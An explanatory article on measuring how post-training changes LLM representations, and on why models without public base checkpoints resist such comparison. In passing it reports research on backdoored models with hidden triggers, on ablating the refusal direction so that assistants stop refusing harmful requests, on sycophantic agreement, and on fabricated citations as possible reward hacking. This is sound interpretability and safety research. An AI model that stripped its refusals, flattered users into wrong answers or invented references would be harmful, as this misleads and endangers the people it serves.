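# Studying how post-training changes the representations of distilled and closed chat models that have no public base checkpoint

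## Comparing a model's representations before and after post-training

A large language model is a neural network that predicts the next token of a text, where a token is a word or part of one. Developers build it in two phases, pretraining and post-training. In pretraining, the network learns to continue text from a very large corpus, and its weights at the end of this phase form the base checkpoint. A base model continues whatever text it is given, so it may follow a question with an answer or with more questions, as many web pages do. Post-training turns the base model into an assistant that answers or declines requests in the format of a conversation.

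Post-training usually runs in stages. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model learns to imitate example dialogues. Preference training often comes next, using methods such as direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the model to favor the better of two candidate answers. Many developers then add reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model generates answers and a scoring rule rewards the good ones. A few open projects publish a checkpoint (the model's saved weights) after every stage. More often, developers release a base checkpoint and the finished assistant, only the finished assistant, or, for a closed model, only an interface.

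One influential view is that post-training changes little inside the network. *Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) traces this view to the superficial alignment hypothesis of Zhou and colleagues (2023), according to which a model learns what it knows in pretraining and post-training mainly teaches it a format and a style. The view fits findings that a few well-chosen examples, or a suitable prompt to a base model, can bring out much of a finished assistant's behaviour. But two networks can produce similar text by different internal means, so the direct test is to compare the internals of the base and post-trained checkpoints, which is impossible without access to the base checkpoint.

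### What there is to compare

For every token, the network computes a vector of numbers at each layer. Researchers usually mean this vector, called the activation, when they refer to the model's representation of the text so far. In Llama-3.1-8B, an open-weight Meta model that many of these studies use, the vector has 4,096 entries and there are 32 layers. Each layer takes the vector as input, adds something to it and passes the sum on. This running sum is called the residual stream. Part of what a layer adds comes from its attention heads, small components that carry information from earlier tokens to later ones. Llama-3.1-8B has 1,024 attention heads in total.

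A single entry of an activation rarely means anything to a human reader. A direction often does. To find a direction for truth, a researcher gives the model a set of true statements and a set of false ones, averages the activations of each group at one layer, and subtracts:

v = mean(h | true) − mean(h | false)

A probe is a simple classifier on the same vectors. It computes a weighted sum w·h + b and classifies the text by whether the result is positive. A probe that works shows that the information can be read from the vectors, but not that the model uses it. Steering tests whether the model uses it. The researcher adds a multiple of v to the activation while the model is running, or removes the activation's component along v (called ablation), and checks whether the output changes.

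Averaging over labelled examples finds only concepts that someone thought to label, whereas a sparse autoencoder (SAE) needs no labels. It learns a large dictionary of directions, called features, and approximates each activation as a sum, h ≈ b + f₁v₁ + f₂v₂ + …, in which nearly all of the coefficients f are zero for any given token. People can interpret many of the features as concepts by reading the texts on which they are active.

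### Subtracting one checkpoint from the other

The paired comparison is short to describe. Choose a text x. Run it through the base model and through the post-trained model. Record the activation at the same layer and the same token in each. Subtract:

d(x) = h_post(x) − h_base(x)

We can learn little from one such difference, but patterns appear over thousands of texts. For example, d may be large on harmful requests and small on recipes, or it may point in the same direction whenever the user asks about the model itself. Researchers call the systematic search for such patterns model diffing. They have several dictionary methods for it, including crosscoders, which learn features from both models at once.

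Dumas, Minder and Nanda (2025), in *What We Learned Trying to Diff Base and Chat Models*, trained a sparse autoencoder directly on d(x), the difference in activations between the base and chat versions of Google's Gemma 2 2B. To test whether the resulting features account for the difference in the models' behaviour, they added the autoencoder's reconstruction of d(x) to the base model's activations, ran the sum through the chat model's remaining layers, and compared the predicted next tokens with those of the real chat model. The reconstruction closed 88 per cent of the gap left by uncorrected base activations, while reproducing 82 per cent of the variance in d(x). Dumas and colleagues take this as a hint that part of the difference between the checkpoints is noise that doesn't affect behaviour. The leftover error closed 30 per cent of the gap by itself, so the two shares overlap and can't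 be read as separate parts of the gap.

Subtracting one model's activations from another's makes sense only if each coordinate plays the same role in both models, which need not be the case. If you renumber the entries of a trained network's residual stream and adjust every weight that reads or writes them to match, the outputs stay exactly the same, but the activations no longer match the old ones entry by entry. Two models that started from different random weights therefore have no reason to share a numbering, even if their architectures are identical. Post-training, however, starts from the base model's weights and changes them step by step, and nothing in the procedure favors a renumbering, so the assistant tends to keep the base model's coordinate system.

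A chat model is expected to share its base model's coordinate system for representations, and this has held up fairly well. Dumas and colleagues replaced the layers of base Gemma 2 2B one by one with those of the chat model. If the coordinate systems had drifted apart, the hybrids should have produced incoherent text. Instead, their behaviour shifted smoothly from base to chat. With half the layers replaced, the hybrid followed instructions in the base model's blunt manner. When asked who had trained it, an early hybrid named ChatGPT and OpenAI. The answer changed to Gemma and Google only after layers 20 to 25 came from the chat model.

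Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, reports that MacDiarmid and colleagues (2024) built several models with hidden triggers for harmful behaviour and found that a direction that detected this behaviour transferred between models with the same base, but not across bases. Transfer can also fail between models that share a base. Kissane and colleagues (2024), whose results Tsatsos also describes, applied sparse autoencoders from base models to the matching chat models. On Mistral-7B, the base dictionary preserved 98.85 per cent of the chat model's predictive performance, against 99.01 per cent for a dictionary trained on the chat model. On the first-generation Gemma 2B, the base dictionary reconstructed the chat activations poorly.

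Giving a base model and an assistant the same text is difficult because assistants are built to take prompts in a chat template, which uses special tokens to mark where the user's and assistant's turns begin and end. A base model may never have learned those tokens. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026) reports that the base version of Qwen3-1.7B, a small model from Alibaba, answers chat-formatted prompts with gibberish. The study therefore used plain prompts for the base model and chat-formatted ones for the assistant. On introspective questions, the word "experience" appeared at a rate of 15 per cent in the base model and 35 per cent in the assistant, though the study acknowledges that the template may account for some of that difference.

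One can also strip the template from both sides of the comparison, as Tsatsos did, so that every model reads identical tokens. But an assistant without its template is running in conditions its developer did not train it for. Stripping the template also removes some of the tokens where Dumas and colleagues found effects of chat training.

### Measuring the difference

Suppose for simplicity that activations have only two entries, and that some text gives h_base = (3, 1) and h_post = (3, 2). The difference is d = (0, 1). Is that a large change?

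The most common measure is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between the two vectors. For (3, 1) and (3, 2), it is (3·3 + 1·2) / (√10 · √13) = 11/11.40 = 0.965, which indicates little change, since 1 means that the vectors point the same way. However, the output of a probe that reads the second entry doubles from 1 to 2, while a probe on the first entry gives 3 both times. All three results are correct, so calling the change "small" is meaningful only if the measure is specified.

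Cosine similarity can miss important changes in activations with thousands of entries, because a concept may occupy one direction that contributes little to the length of the whole vector. A cosine of 0.9998 still allows a perpendicular change of 2 per cent of the vector's length, which can be large compared with the vector's original component along that direction. Cosine similarity also ignores length, so it would be exactly 1 if post-training simply doubled every activation. Researchers also use it to compare directions, such as the one that represents truth in each model. This measures how closely the two directions align, but not how far apart true and false statements lie in either model.

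Centered kernel alignment (CKA) compares whole collections of activations. Put the base activations for n texts into a matrix X, one row per text, and the post-trained ones into Y, and subtract from each column its mean. In its linear form the measure is

CKA(X, Y) = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖)

where ‖A‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries of A. The result runs from 0 to 1. It is high when texts that lie close together in one model also lie close together in the other. Rotating all the activations of one model leaves CKA unchanged, which is a virtue for models with unrelated coordinate systems and a weakness for a base model and its own assistant, where a rotation may be the very thing one wants to detect. A uniform shift disappears too. If post-training added (0, 1) to the activation of every text in the little example, CKA would be exactly 1, while a probe that says "yes"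 above 1.5 on the second entry would have changed its verdict on the text that moved from 1 to 2.

A more practical test is probe transfer, which means training a probe on the base model, applying it unchanged to the assistant, and measuring how much accuracy it loses. Tsatsos did this for four base models with a probe that separates unsafe from safe requests. Each base model had two successors, its developer's instruction-tuned version and a reasoning model trained on another model's outputs. In the successors, the direction from safe to unsafe had turned by 17 to 35 degrees. Yet the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that a random unsafe prompt scores higher than a random safe one, changed by only −0.011 to +0.027 on the main test set. A probe responds only to movement along its own weight vector, so a representation can turn a long way before the probe gets much worse. AUC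 also depends only on the order of the scores, so the uniform shift described in the last paragraph would not change it, even though a fixed alarm threshold would start to make errors. Good transfer therefore shows that the probe's original direction still separates the two classes, but not whether the new model has acquired further distinctions.

Activation patching tests what the network does with its activations, which none of these measures shows. The researcher runs a model on one prompt, copies an activation at a chosen layer and token, inserts it into a second run, and checks whether the answer changes. If both runs use the same model, patching shows which layers and tokens matter for a task, and the researcher can compare the results for the base model and the assistant. The researcher can also copy an activation from one checkpoint into the other. If it has the same effect there,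 the receiving layers can use it. If it does not, the reason is unclear, because it may be a new kind of activation or the receiving layers may have changed. Patching also needs a task with a measurable answer that both models can perform, and base models often cannot perform such tasks.

### What pairs with a public base checkpoint show

Du, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, applied most of these measures to the same models, chiefly Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B with their official assistants. They added versions of both base models after supervised fine-tuning on Tulu, an open data collection. The official assistants were not trained from these versions. Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and the Tulu model share a base but have different training data, which matters for one of the paper's inferences.

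Their first experiment, on facts, uses pairs of true and false statements that differ only in the subject ("The city of Paris is in France", "The city of Seattle is in France"). The model labels each statement as true or false. The researchers copied activations from the true run into the false run, one token and one layer at a time, and recorded where this pushed the answer towards "true". For Llama, the resulting maps of the base model and the assistant correlate at 0.98 or above on all seven sets of statements. This overstates the match a little, because Du and colleagues set the lower half of each map's range to zero before computing the correlation, so a few strong positions dominate it. Individual positions still differ by as much as half the scale, but in both maps the strong positions are the subject, the object and the last token.

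Du and colleagues then patched activations across checkpoints. Base activations patched into the post-trained model almost always changed the answer, while post-trained activations patched into the base model often did not. They report this in heat maps and prose, without a success rate, and conclude that the old representations of facts remain valid after post-training and that new ones have formed beside them. The asymmetry suggests this, but it would also arise if the base model's later layers were worse at turning a post-trained activation into the word "TRUE", which would be a difference in readout rather than in representation.

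The truth direction barely moved during post-training. Du and colleagues built a probe from the base model's direction, using five sets of statements, and tested it on a sixth. On the Llama assistant's activations, it scored within four percentage points of a probe built from the assistant itself, higher on three of the six sets and lower on the other three. Steering with the base direction also flipped the assistant's true-or-false answers about as well as steering with the assistant's own. On statements about cities, however, the base probe was right 81 per cent of the time on the base model and 96 per cent of the time on the assistant, so true and false statements had become much easier to separate along that direction. On the other five sets, the probe's accuracy differed by four points or less between the two models.

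The results for refusal were different. The refusal direction points from the average representation of harmless instructions to that of harmful ones, and Du and colleagues chose the layer and token where it worked best. They removed the direction while the assistant read harmful requests, or added it while the assistant read harmless ones, and counted the replies that began with a phrase such as "I can't".

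| Assistant | Harmful requests refused | …after removing its own direction | …after removing the base model's | Harmless requests refused after adding its own | …after adding the base model's |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 98% | 1% | 95% | 100% | 8% |
| Gemma-2-9B-it | 98% | 0% | 87% | 75% | 9% |
| Qwen-1.5-0.5B-chat | 85% | 4% | 13% | 68% | 27% |

In Llama and Gemma, the base model's refusal direction barely works on the assistant. Du and colleagues report the same conclusion for Qwen, but it is hard to reconcile with their own finding that removing the base direction cut refusals from 85 to 13 per cent. In Llama, the best position was the fourth token from the end of the prompt for the base model and the last token for the assistant, and the two models read different templates. The low cosine between their refusal directions therefore partly reflects a comparison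 of different places in different prompts. In Gemma, both directions come from the last token and the transfer still fails, so Gemma is better evidence that post-training rebuilt part of the model's representations.

Adding the base direction made the Tulu sibling refuse 85 per cent of harmless requests, compared with 59 per cent for the base model. Du and colleagues suggest that supervised fine-tuning left the model prone to refuse and that the preference stage behind Meta's assistant then reduced this tendency. But Meta's assistant was not built from the Tulu model, so differences in training data would also explain the gap between the two. Inferring what each stage did requires snapshots from the same training run.

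They also looked at confidence. Post-trained models are often more certain of their answers than base models, and earlier work had linked certainty to "entropy neurons", units in the last layers that sharpen or flatten the prediction without changing the ranking of tokens. Base and post-trained models shared eight to ten of the top ten such neurons. This component had not changed, so the difference in confidence must come from somewhere else, but comparing two checkpoints can rule out only the components that researchers examine.

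Post-training can also amplify something already there, rather than preserve it unchanged or rebuild it. Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026) report such a case in *Tracing Mechanisms of Sycophantic Agreement in Language Models*. They studied how a model that answers a factual question correctly on its own switches to a wrong answer once the user states it as an opinion. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, they patched the output of single attention heads from the run without the opinion into the run with it, and scored each head from 0 (the wrong answer stands) to 1 (the correct answer is fully restored). They found two groups of heads: those in layers 0 to 16 bring in the user's opinion, and those from layer 17 onwards retrieve whichever answer the model is going to give, whether or not the user stated an opinion.

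They repeated the analysis on the base checkpoint. Seven of the ten strongest early heads and nine of the ten strongest late heads were the same in both models. Across all late heads, the effects correlated at 0.96 between the two models and were equal in size, averaging about 0.12 for the top ten in each. The early heads' effects correlated at 0.68, and the ten strongest in the assistant averaged 0.116 in that model and 0.051 in the base model. So the mechanism for giving in to a user exists before any assistant training, and post-training more than doubles the average effect of its strongest early heads.

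The doubling may be somewhat overstated, because Chen and colleagues picked those ten heads for being strongest in the assistant, which tends to favour the assistant in the comparison. The slope over all early heads, 1.33, is a more conservative estimate of the amplification. The base model has no chat format and may have no settled convention that "I" is the user and "you" the model, so the researchers replaced "I believe the answer is" with a bare assertion in both conditions. The assistant still kept its chat template, which could also affect the comparison. They tested only one pair of checkpoints.

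Attributing a change to a particular stage of post-training requires a checkpoint from every stage. The Allen Institute for AI released these for OLMo 2, and Davidson, Gureckis and colleagues (2025) used the 7B version in *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?* They wanted to capture how the model internally represents an instruction such as "map a country to its capital". For each of about 50 simple tasks, they recorded the average output of every attention head while the model read successful instruction prompts. They then picked the 20 heads that most raised the probability of the right answer and summed those heads' averages into one vector. Finally, they gave the model a query with no instruction, added the vector a third of the way up the network, and counted correct answers.

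Vectors from the base model worked less well than vectors from the later snapshots. Accuracy with these vectors rose after supervised fine-tuning and again after preference optimization, but hardly changed after reinforcement learning, the last stage. The outputs alone would not have shown this, because with the instructions written out in the prompt, the base model already solved 82 per cent of the items and the three later snapshots solved 83 to 84 per cent. So post-training changed something about how the model represents an instruction, but hardly changed how well it followed these instructions. The evidence covers one model family and one run per setting, on tasks with single-word answers.

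Davidson and colleagues also added the post-trained model's instruction vectors to the base model. In OLMo 2 and two other families, this brought the base model nearly to the level that the same vectors reach in the post-trained model. This seems at odds with the failures Du and colleagues saw when they patched factual activations from the post-trained model into the base model, but the operations differ. Patching replaces everything at a position, including anything the base model's computation depended on there, whereas steering adds one vector to what is already there. Adding the vectors to the base model had little or a mildly negative effect in the small Llama 3.2 models, whose base checkpoints are themselves distilled, meaning they were trained on another model's outputs or output probabilities.

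Tsatsos offers some independent support for the finding that the reinforcement stage changes representations little. In a preliminary check, he found that models post-trained with reinforcement learning alone had activations with a cosine of at least 0.9998 to those of their base models, so he dropped them from his study of transfer. However, these models and their training differed from those in the original finding, and a cosine that high still allows the 2 per cent of sideways movement calculated above. Nobody has yet shown whether the representation of a particular concept changed within that 2 per cent.

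## Which models lack a base checkpoint, and what cannot be measured without one

The studies described so far compared checkpoints that developers had published, mostly of models with fewer than ten billion parameters. Outsiders cannot make this comparison for many other models. Some developers publish the finished model's weights but no earlier checkpoint. Others publish a base checkpoint already trained on assistant-style text or another model's outputs, so the "before" measurement includes some of what the researcher wants to attribute to post-training. Developers of closed models keep the base checkpoint private, and outsiders cannot read the finished model's activations either.

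### Finished weights without a base

OpenAI's two gpt-oss models are the clearest case. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), they have 117 and 21 billion parameters and were pretrained on trillions of tokens, then trained with reinforcement learning similar to that used for o3, one of the company's closed models. A pretrained version of each must therefore have existed, but OpenAI did not release either, as Interconnects' newsletter post *gpt-oss* noted on the day of the release. In April 2026, the top ten models on OpenAI's page on Hugging Face, where developers publish weights, still included no base version.

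Anyone can download gpt-oss and record its activations, so researchers can train probes on it, steer it, and patch activations from one run into another. They cannot compute the difference d(x), because they have no h_base to subtract. Even if OpenAI released the base later, d(x) might not reflect post-training alone. OpenAI post-trained the models with most of their weights quantized, or rounded to about four bits each to save memory. If the base used more precise weights, some of the difference would come from the rounding.

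Microsoft also released Phi-4 only as a chat model, without its base checkpoint. Other language models generated much of its pretraining text, so the base probably wouldn't have been a clean baseline for measuring the effects of post-training either.

Whether a model in Alibaba's Qwen family has a public base checkpoint depends on its size. The Qwen3.5 generation, described in *Alibaba's latest flagship models are open-weights MoE performers*, ranges from less than one billion to 397 billion parameters. Qwen's model card for the 9-billion-parameter assistant names a separate base checkpoint. For the 397-billion-parameter model, Qwen states that the repository holds post-trained weights. This is weak evidence that the model has no public base checkpoint, since the 9-billion model's card contains the same sentence. *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (Binz, Akata and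 colleagues, 2026) provides stronger evidence. It needed base models for a large comparison and reports that none are available in the larger sizes of the latest Qwen generations.

The same caution applies to the next generation, Qwen3.6. Alibaba Cloud announced open weights for a 35-billion-parameter model, and Qwen describes the weights of a 27-billion-parameter model as post-trained, but neither statement shows whether a base version is available.

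Some large models do have a base checkpoint. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) started from NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Super 120B Base, which had received no post-training and is about as large as the larger gpt-oss model.

### Base checkpoints that are not a clean "before"

A checkpoint with "base" in its name may have been trained on parts of the assistant format. Qwen describes Qwen3.5-35B-A3B-Base as "pre-trained only", but adds that it had already trained the control tokens of the official chat template so that developers who fine-tune the model with little compute do not have to teach it these tokens first. This may also help researchers, since the base version of the older Qwen3-1.7B answered chat-formatted prompts with gibberish. But Qwen does not state on the model card what text the tokens appeared in. If it was dialogue between a user and an assistant, some of the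 assistant's representations may already exist in the checkpoint used as the "before" in a comparison.

A checkpoint trained only to predict the next token may still have been trained to respond to fine-tuning in a particular way. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* trained the Nemotron base on another 600 million tokens, using the same next-token objective as in pretraining. Half of the tokens came from documents about AIs that may misbehave in one specially marked context and behave normally elsewhere. This stage, called midtraining, was meant to influence how the model would respond to later fine-tuning. The model was taught the chat template only afterwards, with 200,000 conversations. A developer could do the same midtraining before saving a base checkpoint, and the file's name and format would not show it.

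Naboulsi (2026), in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, found that one base model, Qwen2.5-72B, behaved unexpectedly like an assistant. He put 900 questions about law, science and medicine to several models, with and without a request for at least two citations, and counted the answers that contained at least one made-up reference. The request made post-trained models fabricate references much more often. In the three base models he tested first, it reduced fabrication from 7.4 per cent of answers to none in OLMo-2-13B, from 17.0 to 7.2 per cent in Llama-3.1-8B, and from 23.0 to 0.2 per cent in Llama-3.1-70B. In Qwen2.5-72B, fabrication rose from 47.8 to 71.7 per cent.

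Naboulsi says he does not know why. Assistant-style dialogue in the pretraining data would explain it, but a strong base model might also learn to comply with such requests from ordinary web text. The low rates in the other base models are less impressive than they look, because base models often ignored the request. OLMo's base, for example, produced a citation in only 5.3 per cent of its answers across all prompts.

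*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a book on post-training methods, describes another problem with Qwen's base models. In some experiments, reinforcement learning with random rewards improved scores on a math benchmark. Random rewards carry no information about which answers are right, so the improvement suggests that the base model had already trained on material very close to the benchmark. According to the book, such contamination confounded many early studies that applied reinforcement learning to Qwen 2.5 and Qwen 3 base models. A researcher who compared the checkpoints before and after would have attributed to reinforcement learning what the model had learned in pretraining.

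Distillation can also come before the base checkpoint. The small Llama 3.2 base models and the pretrained versions of Google's Gemma 3 are both distilled. Interconnects mentions distillation as one reason developers have found Gemma models harder to fine-tune. These bases are public and usable, but comparing one with its chat model shows only the changes made after the teacher had already influenced the base.

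A distilled model may therefore have a public base. DeepSeek made the distilled versions of its R1 reasoning model by fine-tuning public Qwen2.5 and Llama checkpoints on text that R1 had written. Anyone can still download those checkpoints and compare the student, its starting point and the teacher. Tsatsos's study of probe transfer also used distilled reasoning models with public bases. However, the largest of DeepSeek's students, with 70 billion parameters, began as Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, which was already an assistant. Subtracting that starting point from the student shows what fine-tuning on R1's text added but leaves out the effects of Meta's earlier post-training.

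Outside researchers cannot observe how post-training changes the representations of the Claude, GPT and Gemini assistants. Their developers can compare internal checkpoints, but even the pretrained ones may have assistant traits, since Anthropic has observed assistant-like replies from one of its pretrained models.

| Model | Public weights | Starting point | Main obstacle to a before-and-after comparison |
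|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b, gpt-oss-20b | Finished model only | Not released | No "before" |
| Phi-4 | Finished model only | Not released | No "before" |
| Qwen3.5-397B-A17B | Finished model only | Not available, as Binz and colleagues report for the larger sizes | No "before" |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | Finished model and base | Public | The base already knew the chat template's control tokens |
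| Qwen3.5-9B | Finished model and base | Public | Unknown share of assistant-style text in pretraining |
| Gemma 3 | Finished models and bases | Public | The bases are themselves distilled |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled models | Finished models and starting points | Public Qwen2.5 and Llama checkpoints | The 70B student started from an assistant |
| Claude, GPT and Gemini assistants | None | Inside the developer only | No activations from either checkpoint |

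The rows for Phi-4, Gemma 3 and the DeepSeek students describe the original releases of late 2024 and early 2025. Developers sometimes add checkpoints later and can change their practice between generations, so the Gemma 3 row may not apply to later Gemma models.

### Two finished models do not reveal two histories

Suppose that a researcher has no base for either of two assistants, A and B, and compares the finished models instead. A probe for some concept scores 0.72 on A and 0.70 on B. It is tempting to conclude that post-training treated the concept in much the same way in both. But each final score is the sum of a base score and a change, so

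final A − final B = (change in A − change in B) + (base A − base B)

The researcher has measured only the left side. Here are three histories, with invented scores, that all produce the same finished models:

| A, base to final | B, base to final | Change in A − change in B | Base A − base B | Final A − final B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 to 0.72 | 0.75 to 0.70 | +0.17 | −0.15 | 0.02 |
| 0.72 to 0.72 | 0.70 to 0.70 | 0.00 | +0.02 | 0.02 |
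| 0.80 to 0.72 | 0.60 to 0.70 | −0.18 | +0.20 | 0.02 |

The finished models differ by 0.02 in all three histories. In the first, post-training raised A's score by 0.12 and lowered B's by 0.05. In the second, it changed neither model, and in the third, it lowered A's score and raised B's.

A's final score of 0.72 only loosely limits how much post-training could have changed it. If the probe's accuracy can lie anywhere between 0.5, which is chance, and 1, the change from A's base lies between −0.28 and +0.22. That range includes every answer a researcher would care about, including no change. Narrowing it requires outside knowledge about the base, such as evidence that all base models of a certain size score about 0.6 on this probe.

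Collecting more finished models does not help, because each one adds one measured number and two unknowns, its base score and its change. Adding more probes does not help either, because each probe adds its own pair of unknowns for every model.

Two assistants that share a base, such as Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and the Tulu model described earlier, are an exception. The second bracket is then zero, so the difference between the finished models equals the difference between their changes. But without the base, we can learn only that post-training moved one model further than the other along this measure, and we can't tell whether both went up or both went down.

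The decomposition also applies when the released base has already been trained on assistant-style text. Suppose that A's released base scores 0.60 and its chat version scores 0.72, but that the same model scored 0.45 before it was trained on any assistant-style text. The released pair shows a rise of 0.12, while the total effect of assistant-style training is 0.27. The 0.12 correctly measures what changed after the released base, but a researcher would be wrong to report it as the whole effect of making the model an assistant.

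### Why closed models make the problem worse

Testing whether post-training raises fabrication requires comparing models with and without post-training, but every closed assistant has had it. Naboulsi, who registered his hypotheses before querying any model, gives this as his reason for running the main tests on open-weight models. He writes that among closed assistants, whether a model is post-trained is collinear with which model it is. Knowing which model it is determines whether it is post-trained, so a regression cannot assign separate effects to the two variables.

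To see this, write the score of model i as

score_i = m_i + β · p_i

where m_i is what the model would score without post-training, p_i is 1 for a post-trained model and 0 for a base model, and β is the effect of post-training. (For simplicity, β is the same for all models.) Among closed assistants, p_i is always 1. One can therefore add any number to β and subtract it from every m_i, and the equation fits the data exactly as well as before. No sample size fixes this.

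A researcher could estimate β by adding open base models to the sample, so that p_i is 0 for some models. But the estimate would also reflect every other difference between the closed assistants and the open base models, including size, training data and architecture. It would measure the effect of post-training only if the closed models' own bases scored, on average, the same as the open ones, which outsiders cannot check.

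Naboulsi's open-weight results show how much the conclusions depend on which base models are available for comparison. In a statistical model of the data from his original twelve checkpoints, the estimated share of post-trained models' answers with a fabricated citation rose from 34 per cent with a neutral prompt to 74 per cent with a request for citations. In base models, the share fell from 9 to 1 per cent. With only the finished models, he would have seen the 40-point rise but could not have said whether base models respond to the request in the same way. With Qwen2.5-72B as his only base model, he would have seen a 24-point rise before any official post-training, and would probably have concluded that much of the effect predates post-training.

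The study also gives a small reason for caution about applying results from closed models to open ones. In an exploratory phase, Naboulsi tested one small closed model and found that asking for citations led to about 2 percentage points less fabrication than asking for an equally long answer without mentioning citations. In the open post-trained checkpoints, asking for citations led to 28 points more fabrication than the same alternative. Naboulsi draws no conclusion about closed models in general, because one model is weak evidence and the main experiment included no closed models.

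The same limit applies to internal measurements. Naboulsi trained a probe on activations from a compressed copy of Tülu-3-8B, one of the finished models, to tell real citations from fabricated ones. The probe reached an AUC of 0.886 on citations from questions it had not seen. The finished model's activations therefore carry information that correlates with fabrication, but he did not test where that information came from. Someone could test this for Tülu-3-8B by repeating the analysis on its public base, Llama-3.1-8B, although base models produce few citations to analyse. For gpt-oss, one could train the probe but not compare the results with a base model, and for a closed model, outsiders could do neither.

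### The missing checkpoints are not a random sample

In the Qwen family, the missing bases are not a random sample; they belong to the largest models of the newest generations. The behavioural results of Binz and colleagues suggest that generation matters, so findings from the available pairs of base and chat models may not apply to the models without public bases.

The data are transcripts of psychology experiments containing almost 26 million responses from 208,021 people. In one task, participants press one key if a string of letters is an English word and another if it is not. The language model reads the transcript up to each response, and the researchers record the probability p that it assigned to the key the person pressed. The score is −ln p, averaged over responses, so a lower score means a better prediction. A model that assigns the person's choice a probability of 0.5 scores 0.69,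 and one that assigns it 0.25 scores 1.39.

In almost every pair, the base model predicted people better than the assistant made from it. The gap is measured by Cohen's d, the difference between two averages divided by the spread of the individual scores, calculated for each experiment and then averaged over experiments. For instruction-tuned Qwen models, the average gap was 0.02 in Qwen2, 0.04 in Qwen2.5, 0.13 in Qwen3 and 0.16 in Qwen3.5. Even 0.16 is small by the usual conventions, but it is eight times the Qwen2 gap.

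The assistants were less accurate than the base models even when Binz and colleagues counted only whether the first choice matched. The assistants' greater certainty could worsen the main score even if their first choice were still the most common human one, but it cannot be the only cause of the gap. Adding the chat template, which the main results omit, made the assistants' predictions worse, most of all in Qwen3, so the missing template does not explain the gap either.

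A comparison across models can give the opposite result. Studdiford, Rogers and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering the Computational Ingredients of Human-Like Representations in Large Language Models*, asked 77 open-weight models which of two objects was more similar to a third. From 35,000 such judgements per model, they built a map of 128 concepts and measured how well it matched a map built from human judgements. The instruction-tuned models matched significantly better than the base models (t = 5.11). Both results may be right, since this one concerns similarity between objects and the other concerns responses in hundreds of experiments. But the study's design may also have contributed to the difference. The two groups were not made up entirely of matched pairs, and the task required models to follow an instruction to reply with only the name of an object, which puts base models at a disadvantage.

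Results from one Qwen generation may not hold for another. The Qwen2 pairs alone would have suggested that post-training makes almost no difference on this measure, which would have been wrong for Qwen3.5. The 397-billion-parameter model, which has no public base, is even harder to predict because it is newer than most of the pairs and larger than any of them. Its gap could be 0.16, or much more, or much less. The averages for each generation may also be hard to compare, because the Qwen3.5 figure cannot include the sizes that have no base, whereas Qwen2.5 has a public base with 72 billion parameters. If the gap depends on size, some of the apparent trend across generations could come from the changing mix of sizes.

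The gap can also grow while assistants become more human-like, if base models improve faster. Binz and colleagues find that base models do improve from one generation to the next. Suppose a base model's score falls from 1.70 to 1.60 while its assistant's falls from 1.71 to 1.65. Both predict people better than before, but the gap has grown from 0.01 to 0.05.

Drawing conclusions about representations is even harder, because Binz and colleagues measured only output probabilities, and a change in readout alone could widen the gap. Their results are a reason to doubt that internal findings from older pairs apply unchanged to newer models, but they do not show which findings fail or in which direction.

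Another uncertainty is that the base models may have been pretrained on assistant-style text. Qwen2.5-72B predicted people best of all the models in the study, which is typical of a base model, but in Naboulsi's experiment it reacted to a request for citations like an assistant. If its pretraining data did include assistant-style text, the measured gap between the base and post-trained models of its generation would omit any changes that text had already caused. A trend that starts from such a pair could then reflect changes in pretraining data as well as in post-training.

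The older pairs also differ from the newer models in architecture. Interconnects argues that the most useful models for researchers are dense base models with one to seven billion parameters, where "dense" means that every token passes through all the weights. Many recent large models are mixtures of experts, in which each layer contains many sub-networks and sends each token through only a few of them. In gpt-oss-120b, each token goes through 4 of 128 experts per layer and uses about 5 billion of the model's 117 billion parameters. Post-training can change how such a model routes tokens to experts as well as what those experts compute, whereas a dense pair such as the base and assistant versions of Llama-3.1-8B has no routing to change.

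## Aligning the representations of two unrelated models

Researchers who have no base checkpoint for a model can still compare it with another finished model, but they can't subtract one model's activations from the other's. An activation has 2,880 entries in OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b and 4,096 in DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, a distilled reasoning model built on Alibaba's Qwen3-8B, so their difference is undefined. Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B both use 4,096 entries, but unrelated models don't share a coordinate system, so subtracting their activations would be meaningless. CKA can compare the models despite both problems, but it yields a single similarity score and doesn't show which concepts differ.

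### Pairing activations from different tokenizers

Any comparison needs pairs of activations, one from each model, for the same piece of text. Models from one family usually share a tokenizer, the procedure that cuts text into tokens, so their tokens pair up one to one. Unrelated models cut text differently, so one may treat "1989" as a single token where another has "198" followed by "9".

*Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (Jiralerspong and Bricken, 2026) paired activations from two models by matching the text that their tokens spell. The program steps through both token sequences together and pairs the activations of tokens that spell the same text. When the tokens don't match, it extends whichever side spells the shorter text until the two sides match, then pairs the activations at the last token of each side. For "1989", it pairs the activation at "1989" in one model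 with the activation at "9" in the other, which that model computed after reading "198". The program matched 99 per cent of 1,000 sample texts from start to finish. Most failures were chat texts, often with unusual quotation marks, emoji or other special characters.

The program also skips special tokens, which would include chat-template markers, and this may discard useful evidence. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) compared the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B and found that 40 per cent of the features specific to the chat model were active mainly on template tokens. If gpt-oss-20b is similar, a comparison without those tokens misses many of the places where post-training has its effect.

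### Fitting a linear map by least squares

Once the activations are paired, the simplest way to relate the two spaces is a stitching map, which converts an activation of model A into a prediction of model B's activation for the same text:

T(h_A) = h_A P + b

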